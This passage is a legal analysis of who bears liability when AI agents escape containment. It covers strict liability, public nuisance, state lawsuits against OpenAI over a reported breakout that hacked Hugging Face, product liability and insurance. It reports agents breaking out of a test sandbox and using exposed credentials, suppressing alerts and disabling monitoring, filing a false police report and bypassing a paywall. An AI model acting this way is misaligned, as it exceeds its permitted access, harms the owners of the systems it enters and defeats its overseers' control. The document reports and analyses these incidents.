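US courts apply strict liability to a few activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. The defendant then pays for physical harm that results from the activity. An older version of the *Restatement*, which many courts still use, lists six factors instead, including whether the activity suits its location and whether its value to the community outweighs its dangers.

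*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid* (1990) shows why courts seldom add to the list. A chemical company sent a tank car of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, through a rail yard near Chicago. The car leaked, and the railway that ran the yard spent nearly $1 million on the cleanup. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the company strictly liable for shipping the chemical. He reasoned that acrylonitrile does not corrode a sound tank, so careless maintenance or handling had probably caused the leak, and negligence law could deal with that.

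A coding agent does not meet any part of the test. Businesses use such agents widely, there is no evidence that a properly contained one creates a highly significant risk of physical harm, and most of the harm it might do to a stranger is financial.

Each part is open to argument in the case of OpenAI's test. Few companies test how well agents attack software, but that may not make the activity uncommon in the legal sense. The commentary to section 20 treats electricity transmission as common usage even though few companies operate power lines, because the lines run through the whole community. How much risk remains despite care is also arguable, because much of what went wrong was preventable. The agents found exposed credentials, and the break-out into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July used a publicly known flaw. "Everyone involved" includes the victims, so OpenAI could also point to weaknesses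 in Hugging Face's security.

This argument could harm OpenAI in a negligence case, because if reasonable care would have contained the agents, a jury will want to know why OpenAI's care did not. OpenAI would have to maintain that careful testing is normally safe, that its own testing was careful, and that the July escape was one of the rare failures that care cannot prevent. Conversely, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI lacked necessary safeguards, but the more those safeguards would have helped, the harder it is for a claimant to argue that the activity was abnormally dangerous.

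Physical harm may be the hardest requirement to meet. Copied data and the cost of an investigation are not physical harm, so Hugging Face could have lost much of its claim even if a court had agreed that the test was abnormally dangerous.

### How strict liability changes an operator's choices

A company that must pay whether or not it was careful still has a reason to be careful, because precautions reduce the number of accidents it pays for. In the invented example of the logistics company, a $30,000 virtual machine cuts the expected loss to strangers from $80,000 a year to $20,000. Under strict liability, the company would expect to pay $60,000 less in compensation, so it would buy the machine. It would decline the $50,000 monitoring service, which prevents only $8,000 of loss. It would make the same two choices under negligence law.

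If the company is careful, the victims bear the remaining $20,000 under negligence law, but the company pays it under strict liability. Suppose the agent saves the company $15,000 a year after paying for the agent and the precautions. Under negligence law the company keeps using the agent, although it costs strangers more than it saves the company. Under strict liability the company would lose $5,000 a year on average, so it would stop using the agent or use it less. Posner gave this as a main reason for strict liability. When care cannot make an activity safe enough, strict liability encourages people to move it, change it or do less of it.

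Strict liability can also stop an activity that is worth its risk. Suppose the same agent speeds up deliveries, and customers gain another $10,000 a year that the company cannot charge them for. The total benefit is then $25,000 against a risk of $20,000, but the company still receives only $15,000 of that benefit, so it stops using the agent.

A company has less incentive to take precautions if it cannot pay the full loss. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability probably does worse than negligence in such cases. For example, an operator with only $1.8 million in assets might face a possible loss of $4 million. Under strict liability, buying the $30,000 virtual machine would reduce its expected payment from $36,000 to $9,000. That saves $27,000, which is less than the machine costs, so the operator would not buy it. Under negligence, buying the machine would remove its liability and save the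 full $36,000, so it would buy.

Negligence law can discourage a company from studying the dangers it creates. A company has less to gain from ignorance if it must pay for harm whether or not it was careless, as a commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* observed. Punitive damages would still give it some reason not to investigate, because they often depend on what the defendant knew.

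### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has made the best-known argument for applying strict liability to advanced AI, most recently in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review*. Developers profit from a powerful system, while strangers bear much of the risk. Weil argues that negligence law does not correct this because a victim must name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. There may be no such precaution, since nobody yet knows how to make the most advanced systems reliably safe. The careless step may have been building or releasing the system at all, a decision courts rarely examine.

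Weil would therefore have courts treat training and deploying advanced AI systems with unpredictable and dangerous capabilities as an abnormally dangerous activity, or have legislatures impose strict liability by statute. He would add punitive damages for smaller accidents that show a system could have caused a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for. The developer would then pay for part of that risk in advance, since nobody could collect after the catastrophe. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other claimants cite a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

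The principle behind the argument appears in *Powell v Fall* (1880), where sparks from a steam traction engine burned a farmer's hay, although the engine met the statutory requirements and its owner had not been careless. Lord Justice Bramwell thought the public was better off without the engine if its owner could not make enough from it to pay for the damage it did.

Ramakrishnan replies that the principle works only if the owner also collects all the benefits. AI models are used for so many purposes that much of their value goes to people who never pay the developer. He suspects that liability has already driven useful vaccines from the market for this reason. Strict liability would also influence what developers allow a model to do. A developer that paid for every misuse of medical information, for example, might train its model to refuse questions that it should answer.

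Weil and the economist Steven Shavell answer that the developer should pay for all the harm and the government should subsidise the benefits separately. In theory this is better than using negligence law for both purposes. But Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy would not change the developer's reasons for refusing the medical question, because the developer would receive the money whether or not the model answered. Only a subsidy for particular capabilities in particular circumstances would help, and he doubts that any government could administer one.

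Strict liability could instead apply only to dangerous capabilities, but someone would have to decide which those are. An agent that can attack a power grid by itself would qualify, but it is hard to say whether one that finds flaws in complicated code should, or one that finds them in simple code. Ramakrishnan thinks these capabilities differ only in how much risk they create and how strong a justification they need, which negligence law already considers. He also expects the requirement that an activity not be in common usage to become harder to meet as more developers build such models. Courts are bound by that requirement, but a legislature could impose strict liability without it.

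Much of Ramakrishnan's case concerns models that a developer has released to the public. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a pupil uses the lessons to rob a digital wallet, and it does seem wrong to make the developer pay for that. An escape from a developer's own test is different because the developer built the agent, chose the task and controlled the sandbox, and no outsider misused anything. Courts have also been reluctant to impose this kind of liability on sellers of dangerous things, but a company that runs its own agent is using it rather than selling it. Weil's argument is therefore strongest for dangerous tests, although these also benefit the public if they help others to defend themselves. It is much weaker for a logistics company repairing its route planner. In either case, a statute would have to cover more than physical harm to help a victim such as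 Hugging Face.

### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as the right to use a road or breathe clean air. California's Civil Code requires that it affect a whole community or a considerable number of people, though not necessarily to the same extent. Public officials can sue to have it abated, meaning stopped or cleaned up. Private victims can sue only if the nuisance injured them in some special way.

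A claimant in public nuisance need not always prove negligence, but liability is not purely strict. California judges weigh the seriousness of the harm against the social value of the defendant's conduct. Good precautions help the defendant because they reduce the harm, but they are not a complete defence. A court could find that a carefully run activity still exposes the public to too much danger.

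Recent attempts to use public nuisance claims against whole industries have had mixed results. In *People v ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court upheld a judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, knowing it was hazardous. They had to pay into a fund for removing the paint from houses built before 1951. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, and declined to extend public nuisance to making and selling lawful products.

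The Oklahoma reasoning would help OpenAI less than it helped Johnson & Johnson, because the complaint about the July attack concerns what OpenAI did on its own computers. That is more like a factory polluting a river than a shop selling a product. OpenAI could argue more strongly that the attack violated no public right, because its agents broke into particular computers and the right to keep intruders out of a computer belongs to its owner. The state would have to show that repeated escapes threaten something broader, such as the public's safe use of the internet.

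### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK, the state contends that the dangers of unsafe testing to companies, public bodies and people online outweigh its value to society. OpenAI will probably want the judge to consider the value of testing as a whole, including what it teaches people about defending their systems. But the state's claim is about unsafe testing, so the state wants to count only what OpenAI gained by testing without stronger safeguards, perhaps some time and money. That approach would bring the case close to a dispute about negligence.

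The allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing supports the claim that the danger is widespread. IBTimes UK points out that these were not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. That distinction is easy to miss when Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the July incident "only one of 80 known incidents", as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The complaint does give some examples of access to outsiders' systems, including an allegation that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

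The state must also show that the danger continues, because an order to abate a nuisance concerns the future. For this, the state relies partly on OpenAI's own publications. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports two of them. In early October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI can point to the safeguards it has added since July, which are central to whether any danger remains.

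California's other claim is under the Unfair Competition Law. The state alleges that the unauthorised access was unlawful and that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests. The claim about promises depends mainly on whether the statements were likely to mislead people. A reasonable sandbox would not excuse OpenAI if it had told the public the sandbox was much better than it was. Unlike private claimants, the state does not have to show that it lost money or property.

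The state wants injunctions that would make OpenAI introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also seeks the return of money obtained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant. It could be far larger if the court counted one violation for every customer who saw a misleading promise. None of these remedies would compensate Hugging Face for its repairs.

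OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. He told the Associated Press that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. A nuisance claim would not normally fail because other companies have the same problem, though that might persuade a judge that the solution should come from a legislature. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", which the state can cite as evidence that the danger is serious.

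Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* covers Bonta's newsletter of 22 November and mentions no ruling. None was known by late November.

### Two attempts to stop development

The four non-profits that sued five AI companies on 12 November (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) go further than California. They base their case on the allegation that no reliable method exists for controlling the most advanced systems, and that the companies know this, rather than on missing safeguards. If that is true, no available precaution would be enough, which is close to Weil's reason for strict liability.

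Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other claimants list incidents from press reports to show that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. AI agents allegedly tried to hack a university's digital library, submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. These allegations are untested, and the incidents vary greatly in seriousness.

The non-profits seek only an injunction. Like LASST in its separate suit against OpenAI, they must show that they lost money or property. They must also persuade one judge to halt the work of an industry that legislatures have so far chosen to regulate more lightly. Even if the court agreed about the danger, it could order something narrower, such as outside supervision of tests.

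On 1 June 2026, before the escapes, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, mainly over alleged harm to ChatGPT's users. The claims include unfair trade practices, negligence, failure to warn and public nuisance, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

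On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction. It would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval, and would restrict how the company offers ChatGPT to minors. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the motion cites the attack on Hugging Face and quotes technology leaders' calls for governments to act. Uthmeier presents the injunction as an answer to those calls. OpenAI responded that it had already paused training its most capable models and would resume only with additional safeguards.

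A temporary injunction preserves the status quo until trial, so granting one would mean the judge found that Florida was likely to succeed, not that OpenAI was liable. The escapes are also hard to fit into a case about a consumer chatbot, and OpenAI could argue that restricting ChatGPT would not secure its research sandbox. FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* reported that the judge had not yet ruled, and no ruling was known by late November.

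## Dividing the loss among operator, developer, software vendor and victim

The states' lawsuits would not compensate the victims of an escape, so a victim still has to decide whom to sue, and the operator is seldom the only possible defendant. If the logistics company's agent escapes through a bug in its package server, responsibility may also fall on the vendor that wrote the server software, the developer that trained the model, and the supplier, if it left its own systems easy to enter. A court may divide responsibility among all of them, but contracts and insurance can change who ultimately pays.

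### Those who chose the agent and outsiders

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) distinguishes people who choose to rely on an AI agent from outsiders who have no say in it. A doctor may choose to let an agent read scans, for example, while the patient may not know about the agent. Likewise, a cyclist hit by a partly self-driving car had no say in the driver's choice of that car.

People who choose an agent expect to benefit from it and can decide how far to trust it. Herbosch would generally let them recover from the developer for harm the agent causes them, but would reduce the award if their own carelessness contributed. The better the developer had explained the agent's limits, the more care they would have to take. Outsiders usually cannot protect themselves from an agent they don't know about, so making them bear the loss would not prevent accidents. Herbosch would give them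 a claim against both the developer and the deployer. The deployer would not be strictly liable, but its duty of care would grow with what it knew about the agent.

The supplier is an outsider, but it can protect itself better than a cyclist can. It can install updates and guard its passwords without knowing who or what might break in. Herbosch's argument therefore applies better to the injured warehouse worker than to the supplier.

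### The model's developer

An outsider can sue the developer for carelessly training or testing the model, or for failing to warn the businesses that use it. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, expect developers and providers to bear most of the liability when a system is not capable enough for its task or pursues a goal that conflicts with the user's. A user who tells a system to do harm is liable for that harm. A user may also be liable for giving a system a dangerous task that the user should have known it could not handle.

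When a model escapes, the division of the loss depends heavily on what the developer disclosed. Suppose the developer's tests had shown that the model attacks package servers when it cannot find a file. If the developer published this result, a court could put more of the blame on the logistics company for connecting the model to such a server anyway. If the developer did not disclose it, its own share should be larger.

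Product liability may let a victim recover without proving that the developer was careless. In the United States, the claimant must show that the defendant sold a product, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect caused physical harm. A product can be defective if it departs from the maker's own design, its design is unreasonably dangerous, or its warnings are inadequate. Many states require a claimant who alleges a design defect to show a reasonable alternative design.

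California is more generous to claimants. In *Barker v Lull Engineering* (1978), its Supreme Court held that once a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. California also lets bystanders sue, so the supplier could sue without having bought the agent.

Every copy of a model has the same training, so most complaints about an agent concern its design. A claimant might propose a better design, such as training the model to stop when it meets a blocked connection. Herbosch would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would help victims because a claimant who proves a manufacturing defect does not have to propose a better design.

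### Whether an AI system is a product or a service

OpenAI disputes that product liability applies to ChatGPT. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Victims' relatives, survivors and public bodies brought 41 lawsuits, alleging that OpenAI should have alerted the authorities after its safety system flagged the shooter's conversations about gun violence. In November OpenAI asked a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, to dismiss them. According to the news site Infobae, one of its arguments is that ChatGPT is a dynamic online service and not a static, tangible product. On 17 December the judge will consider whether the cases belong in British Columbia instead, so a US court may never rule on that argument.

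US courts have traditionally limited product liability to tangible things, which gives some support to the argument that an AI system is a service. Herbosch finds that argument strongest when the system's maker runs it and sells the output. In *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a reference book about mushrooms, and the federal appeals court that covers California refused to treat the book's ideas as a product. But the court suggested that software might be a product if it failed to produce the intended result. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed where they concerned defects in its app, but not where they concerned the ideas the app expressed.

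That distinction would favour the supplier, which is complaining about commands that overwrote its cooling software. Herbosch expects courts to classify AI agents as products, but product liability also requires a sale or other commercial supply. OpenAI never sold the research model behind most of the July attack, so product liability would probably not help Hugging Face in the United States.

### Vendor contracts and *Delta v. CrowdStrike*

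The vendor of the package server faces similar claims from outsiders. A program that customers install on their own machines looks more like a product than a chatbot does. The logistics company is in a weaker position than outsiders because it agreed to the vendor's terms, and software contracts commonly cap what the vendor must pay a customer, often at about a year's fees. Such a cap doesn't limit claims by outsiders, who never agreed to it.

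A dispute between Delta Air Lines and the security company CrowdStrike is testing how far such terms protect a vendor. In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world, and Delta cancelled 7,000 flights. Delta puts its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, although Gizmodo notes that it also saved $50 million on fuel. CrowdStrike's lawyer put the company's liability below $10 million, according to the Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024).

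Georgia state judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled in May 2025 that Delta could try to prove that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, meaning far more careless than ordinary negligence requires, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error in its update by testing it on a single computer. The judge also allowed a computer trespass claim. She dismissed the claim that CrowdStrike had deceived Delta before they signed their contract in June 2022, and Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim, as CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports.

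The degree of carelessness matters because Georgia courts generally don't let a contract protect a party from liability for its own gross negligence. If Delta proves only ordinary negligence, the cap may hold. CrowdStrike also argues that Georgia law bars Delta's tort claims altogether. The case was still pending in January 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*. No known ruling decides whether the cap applies.

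The logistics company would probably find it harder than Delta to avoid a cap on the vendor's liability. A vendor that tested its software properly and missed a hidden flaw is probably not grossly negligent, whereas one that skipped a basic test may be.

English law also restricts liability caps. A business cannot exclude liability for negligently causing death or personal injury, and a term that limits liability for other negligent loss must be reasonable. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a faulty program overstated the number of local taxpayers, so a council set its tax too low. The Court of Appeal agreed that the supplier's £100,000 cap was unreasonable, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance.

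### Testing firms and duties an operator cannot pass on

Suppose the logistics company paid a security firm to check its sandbox, and the firm carelessly missed an open route. The company can usually sue the firm for breach of contract, subject to any cap on liability in the contract. The supplier has no contract with the firm, but in the United States, someone who undertakes safety work for a client may still owe outsiders a duty to prevent physical harm, for example if the client relied on the work.

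English courts are more cautious about imposing a duty of care when only property is at stake. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a surveyor let a cracked ship sail after temporary repairs, and it sank with its cargo. The House of Lords held that the surveyor's organisation owed the cargo owners no duty, partly because shipping already had a settled system for dividing such losses between cargo owners and shipowners. But in *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had approved a home-built aircraft owed a duty to a passenger who was hurt when it crashed. The injured warehouse worker would therefore have a better claim against the testing firm than the supplier would.

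A client is not normally liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, so hiring an expert can protect a careful operator. The main exception is a non-delegable duty, which leaves the client liable even if it chose the contractor well. In *Maloney v Rath* (1968), a driver's brakes failed because a mechanic had overhauled them badly three months earlier. The driver had not been careless, but the California Supreme Court held her liable because motorists cannot delegate the duty to maintain their brakes.

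A statute required cars to have working brakes, but no US statute generally requires an ordinary business to keep its agent in a sandbox. This weakens any argument by a victim that a sandbox is to an agent what brakes are to a car. English courts recognise fewer duties of this kind. For dangerous work, they apply the rule only to activities that remain exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions people take, which hardly describes a routine coding agent.

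A testing firm sometimes runs the agent itself, for instance when a developer hires it to measure a model's hacking ability. If the firm sets the agent's tools and limits, it is an operator and can face the same claims as any other operator.

### A victim whose own systems had flaws

Hugging Face's servers had flaws, and the Modal customer's application required no login. Such weaknesses do not excuse the intruder's operator, but a court may reduce a victim's compensation if the victim took too little care of its own interests. In *Froom v Butcher* (1976), the English Court of Appeal suggested reducing a car crash victim's compensation by 25% if a seat belt would have prevented the injuries altogether, even though the other driver caused the crash.

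A flaw that the victim could not reasonably have discovered should not count against it, but a password left in a public file probably should. Even then, the victim could argue that its damages should be reduced only slightly if hundreds of agents had spent days searching for mistakes that an ordinary attacker would have missed. A Hugging Face user whose data the agents copied is not to blame for the platform's security.

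California reduces an award by the victim's share of the fault, however large. Most other US states bar the claim once that share reaches half or, in some states, once it exceeds half. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia generally bar a negligence claim if the victim was careless at all.

### Sharing a $4 million loss

Suppose the supplier loses $4 million, and a jury assigns 50% of the fault to the logistics company, 20% to the vendor, 20% to the developer and 10% to the supplier. The supplier's award falls by $400,000, to $3.6 million.

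Under joint and several liability, the supplier can collect the whole $3.6 million from the logistics company, which can then seek $800,000 each from the vendor and the developer. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the supplier has to collect $2 million from the company and $800,000 from each of the other two. The final division is the same under both rules as long as everyone can pay. If the vendor is bankrupt, the other defendants must cover its $800,000 under joint and several liability, but the supplier loses that money under several liability.

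Suppose the vendor's contract caps everything the company can recover from it at $50,000, including any contribution to a third party's claim. Under joint liability, the company pays the supplier $3.6 million and gets back $800,000 from the developer but only $50,000 from the vendor, so it bears $2.75 million. Under several liability, the cap makes no difference because the company never pays the vendor's share. The cap also doesn't protect the vendor if the supplier sues it directly.

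| Rule and circumstances | Company pays supplier | Company finally bears | Vendor bears | Developer bears | Supplier bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint liability, no cap | $3.6m | $2m | $0.8m | $0.8m | $0.4m |
| Joint liability, $50,000 cap | $3.6m | $2.75m | $0.05m | $0.8m | $0.4m |
| Several liability, with or without the cap | $2m | $2m | $0.8m | $0.8m | $0.4m |
| Several liability, vendor bankrupt | $2m | $2m | $0 | $0.8m | $1.2m |

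Some contracts also require the customer to reimburse the vendor for claims by third parties. The logistics company could then bear the vendor's $800,000 under either rule.

California mixes the two rules. Under section 1431.2 of its Civil Code, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, including property damage, medical bills and lost wages, but only severally liable for non-economic losses, such as pain and suffering. The supplier's whole loss is economic, so it could collect $3.6 million from the company.

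The warehouse worker's position is different. Suppose the injury causes $600,000 of economic loss and $400,000 of pain and suffering, and the supplier, as the employer, still has 10% of the fault. Leaving workers' compensation aside, the worker could collect the full $600,000 from the logistics company but only half of the $400,000, for a total of $800,000.

In England, defendants who cause the same damage are normally jointly liable for all of it. Texas generally imposes joint liability only on a defendant with more than 50% of the fault. If a Texas jury assigned the logistics company 51% of the fault instead of 50%, and the vendor 19%, the company could initially owe $3.6 million instead of $2 million.

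### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) rejects the distinction that OpenAI is drawing in the Tumbler Ridge cases. It treats software as a product however the user gets it, including through the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Claimants must prove a defect but not carelessness, and the directive's disclosure rules and presumptions make the defect easier to prove.

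The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May. Older products stay under the previous rules, although a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). This exception could become important for AI models because developers update them often.

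Only natural persons can claim, which excludes a hacked company such as Hugging Face. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) therefore regards online software sold purely between businesses as largely outside the directive. The directive covers:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself, unless the owner uses the property only for work;
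- destroyed or corrupted data, unless somebody uses the data for work.

Suppose an agent ruins a laptop that a self-employed designer uses both for work and to watch films. She can claim for the laptop because she does not use it only for work, but she cannot claim for a file she uses both at work and at home, because the preamble excludes data used even partly for work. She also cannot claim for private photographs that she can restore from a backup at no cost. Pure economic loss or an invasion of privacy does not by itself give her a claim.

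Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's ability to learn after release and any cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to do so, which could matter for software sold as a sandbox. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. A developer would therefore gain little by arguing that nobody could have predicted what its agent did.

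An operator may also count as a manufacturer if it builds an agent for its own use, or if it substantially modifies someone else's agent outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service. If the logistics company removed an agent's built-in safeguards, it could become liable for defects the change introduced, no matter how carefully it then monitored the agent.

Manufacturers have a defence if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A vendor cannot use this defence merely because its own staff missed the flaw. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), which applied the earlier directive, suppliers of infected blood knew that some bags carried hepatitis C but had no test to show which ones. The English High Court rejected the defence because the risk was known. By that reasoning, a vendor might lose the defence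 for an undiscovered flaw of a familiar type. It would have a better argument if no researcher had described that type of flaw. For as long as the manufacturer can update the product, it must also take account of new knowledge.

A manufacturer owes a victim no less when a third party contributed to the harm. If a defective package server allowed the agent to escape, the injured worker could recover the full loss from the vendor, even if the logistics company had ignored alerts for a week. The vendor could then seek a contribution from the company under national law. Only the fault of the victim, or of someone for whom the victim is responsible, can reduce the award.

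A contract cannot cap the victim's claim, but companies can divide the loss among themselves. For example, a manufacturer may agree to give up any claim against a small software maker whose component it uses. People who supply free open-source software outside a commercial activity are not liable, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is.

### Late national laws

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many were slow to prepare. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published on 3 November, listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished and found no significant progress in 13 states, including France and Spain. The firms disagree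 about Lithuania, whose parliament passed its law in June to take effect on 9 December. Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reported on 1 December that Germany's new rules would cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December.

A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. In a country that has not passed a law to implement it, a victim may have to rely on the old law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. National laws will also differ on some points, such as the state-of-knowledge defence, which Finland does not allow and Germany allows except for genetically engineered products.

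The directive does not apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the older EU rules. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and it expects to report late that year. Northern Ireland must implement the directive under its trading arrangements with the EU, but Eversheds Sutherland found no significant progress there as of September.

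### Insurance and AI exclusions

A victim will recover little of a $3.6 million judgment from a company that has neither the money nor the insurance to pay it. General liability insurance covers injury and property damage, but standard US policies do not treat electronic data as tangible property. The logistics company's insurer might therefore pay for the supplier's spoiled food but not for its deleted orders. Cyber insurance mainly covers the policyholder's own costs after an intrusion, though many policies also cover some claims by others. Reed Smith advises companies selling in the EU to check these policies against the directive's wider scope.

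The supplier may have its own insurance, and an insurer that pays a victim can usually take over the victim's claim and sue whoever caused the loss. Money from other sources can also reduce what an insurer owes. United Airlines' cyber insurer has told a federal court in Illinois that it owes nothing for the CrowdStrike outage because third parties have fully compensated the airline, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

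Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, a company that drafts standard wording for US insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. These exclusions can remove cover for injury and property damage arising from systems that produce text or code, which would probably include a coding agent. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for management and professional liability policies that applies to almost any use of AI. If an operator's policy contains such an exclusion and the operator is held fully liable for an agent's escape, it could have to pay the whole award itself.

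Insurers have reason to be cautious because, as Weil and colleagues point out, many businesses may depend on a few models, so a single failure could affect many of them at once. An insurer can spread the cost of unrelated warehouse fires over many years, but a thousand customers whose agents run on the same model might all claim in the same week. The largest failures, such as that of an AI system controlling critical infrastructure, could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which may be more than insurers can cover.

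Insurers that do offer cover can encourage better precautions by charging less for a well-contained agent. They may also refuse to pay if the operator described its precautions inaccurately. In 2022 the US insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy after a ransomware attack, alleging that its customer had wrongly claimed to use multi-factor authentication, an extra login check. The customer agreed to void the policy. An operator could lose its cover in the same way if it told its insurer that every agent runs in a virtual machine when some do not.

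Weil and colleagues recommend making insurance compulsory for some uses of AI, as it is for most drivers. This would protect outsiders from operators that cannot pay. But if no insurer will cover a particular agent at a price its operator can afford, the legislature would have to decide whether the operator must stop using the agent or the state must provide the cover.
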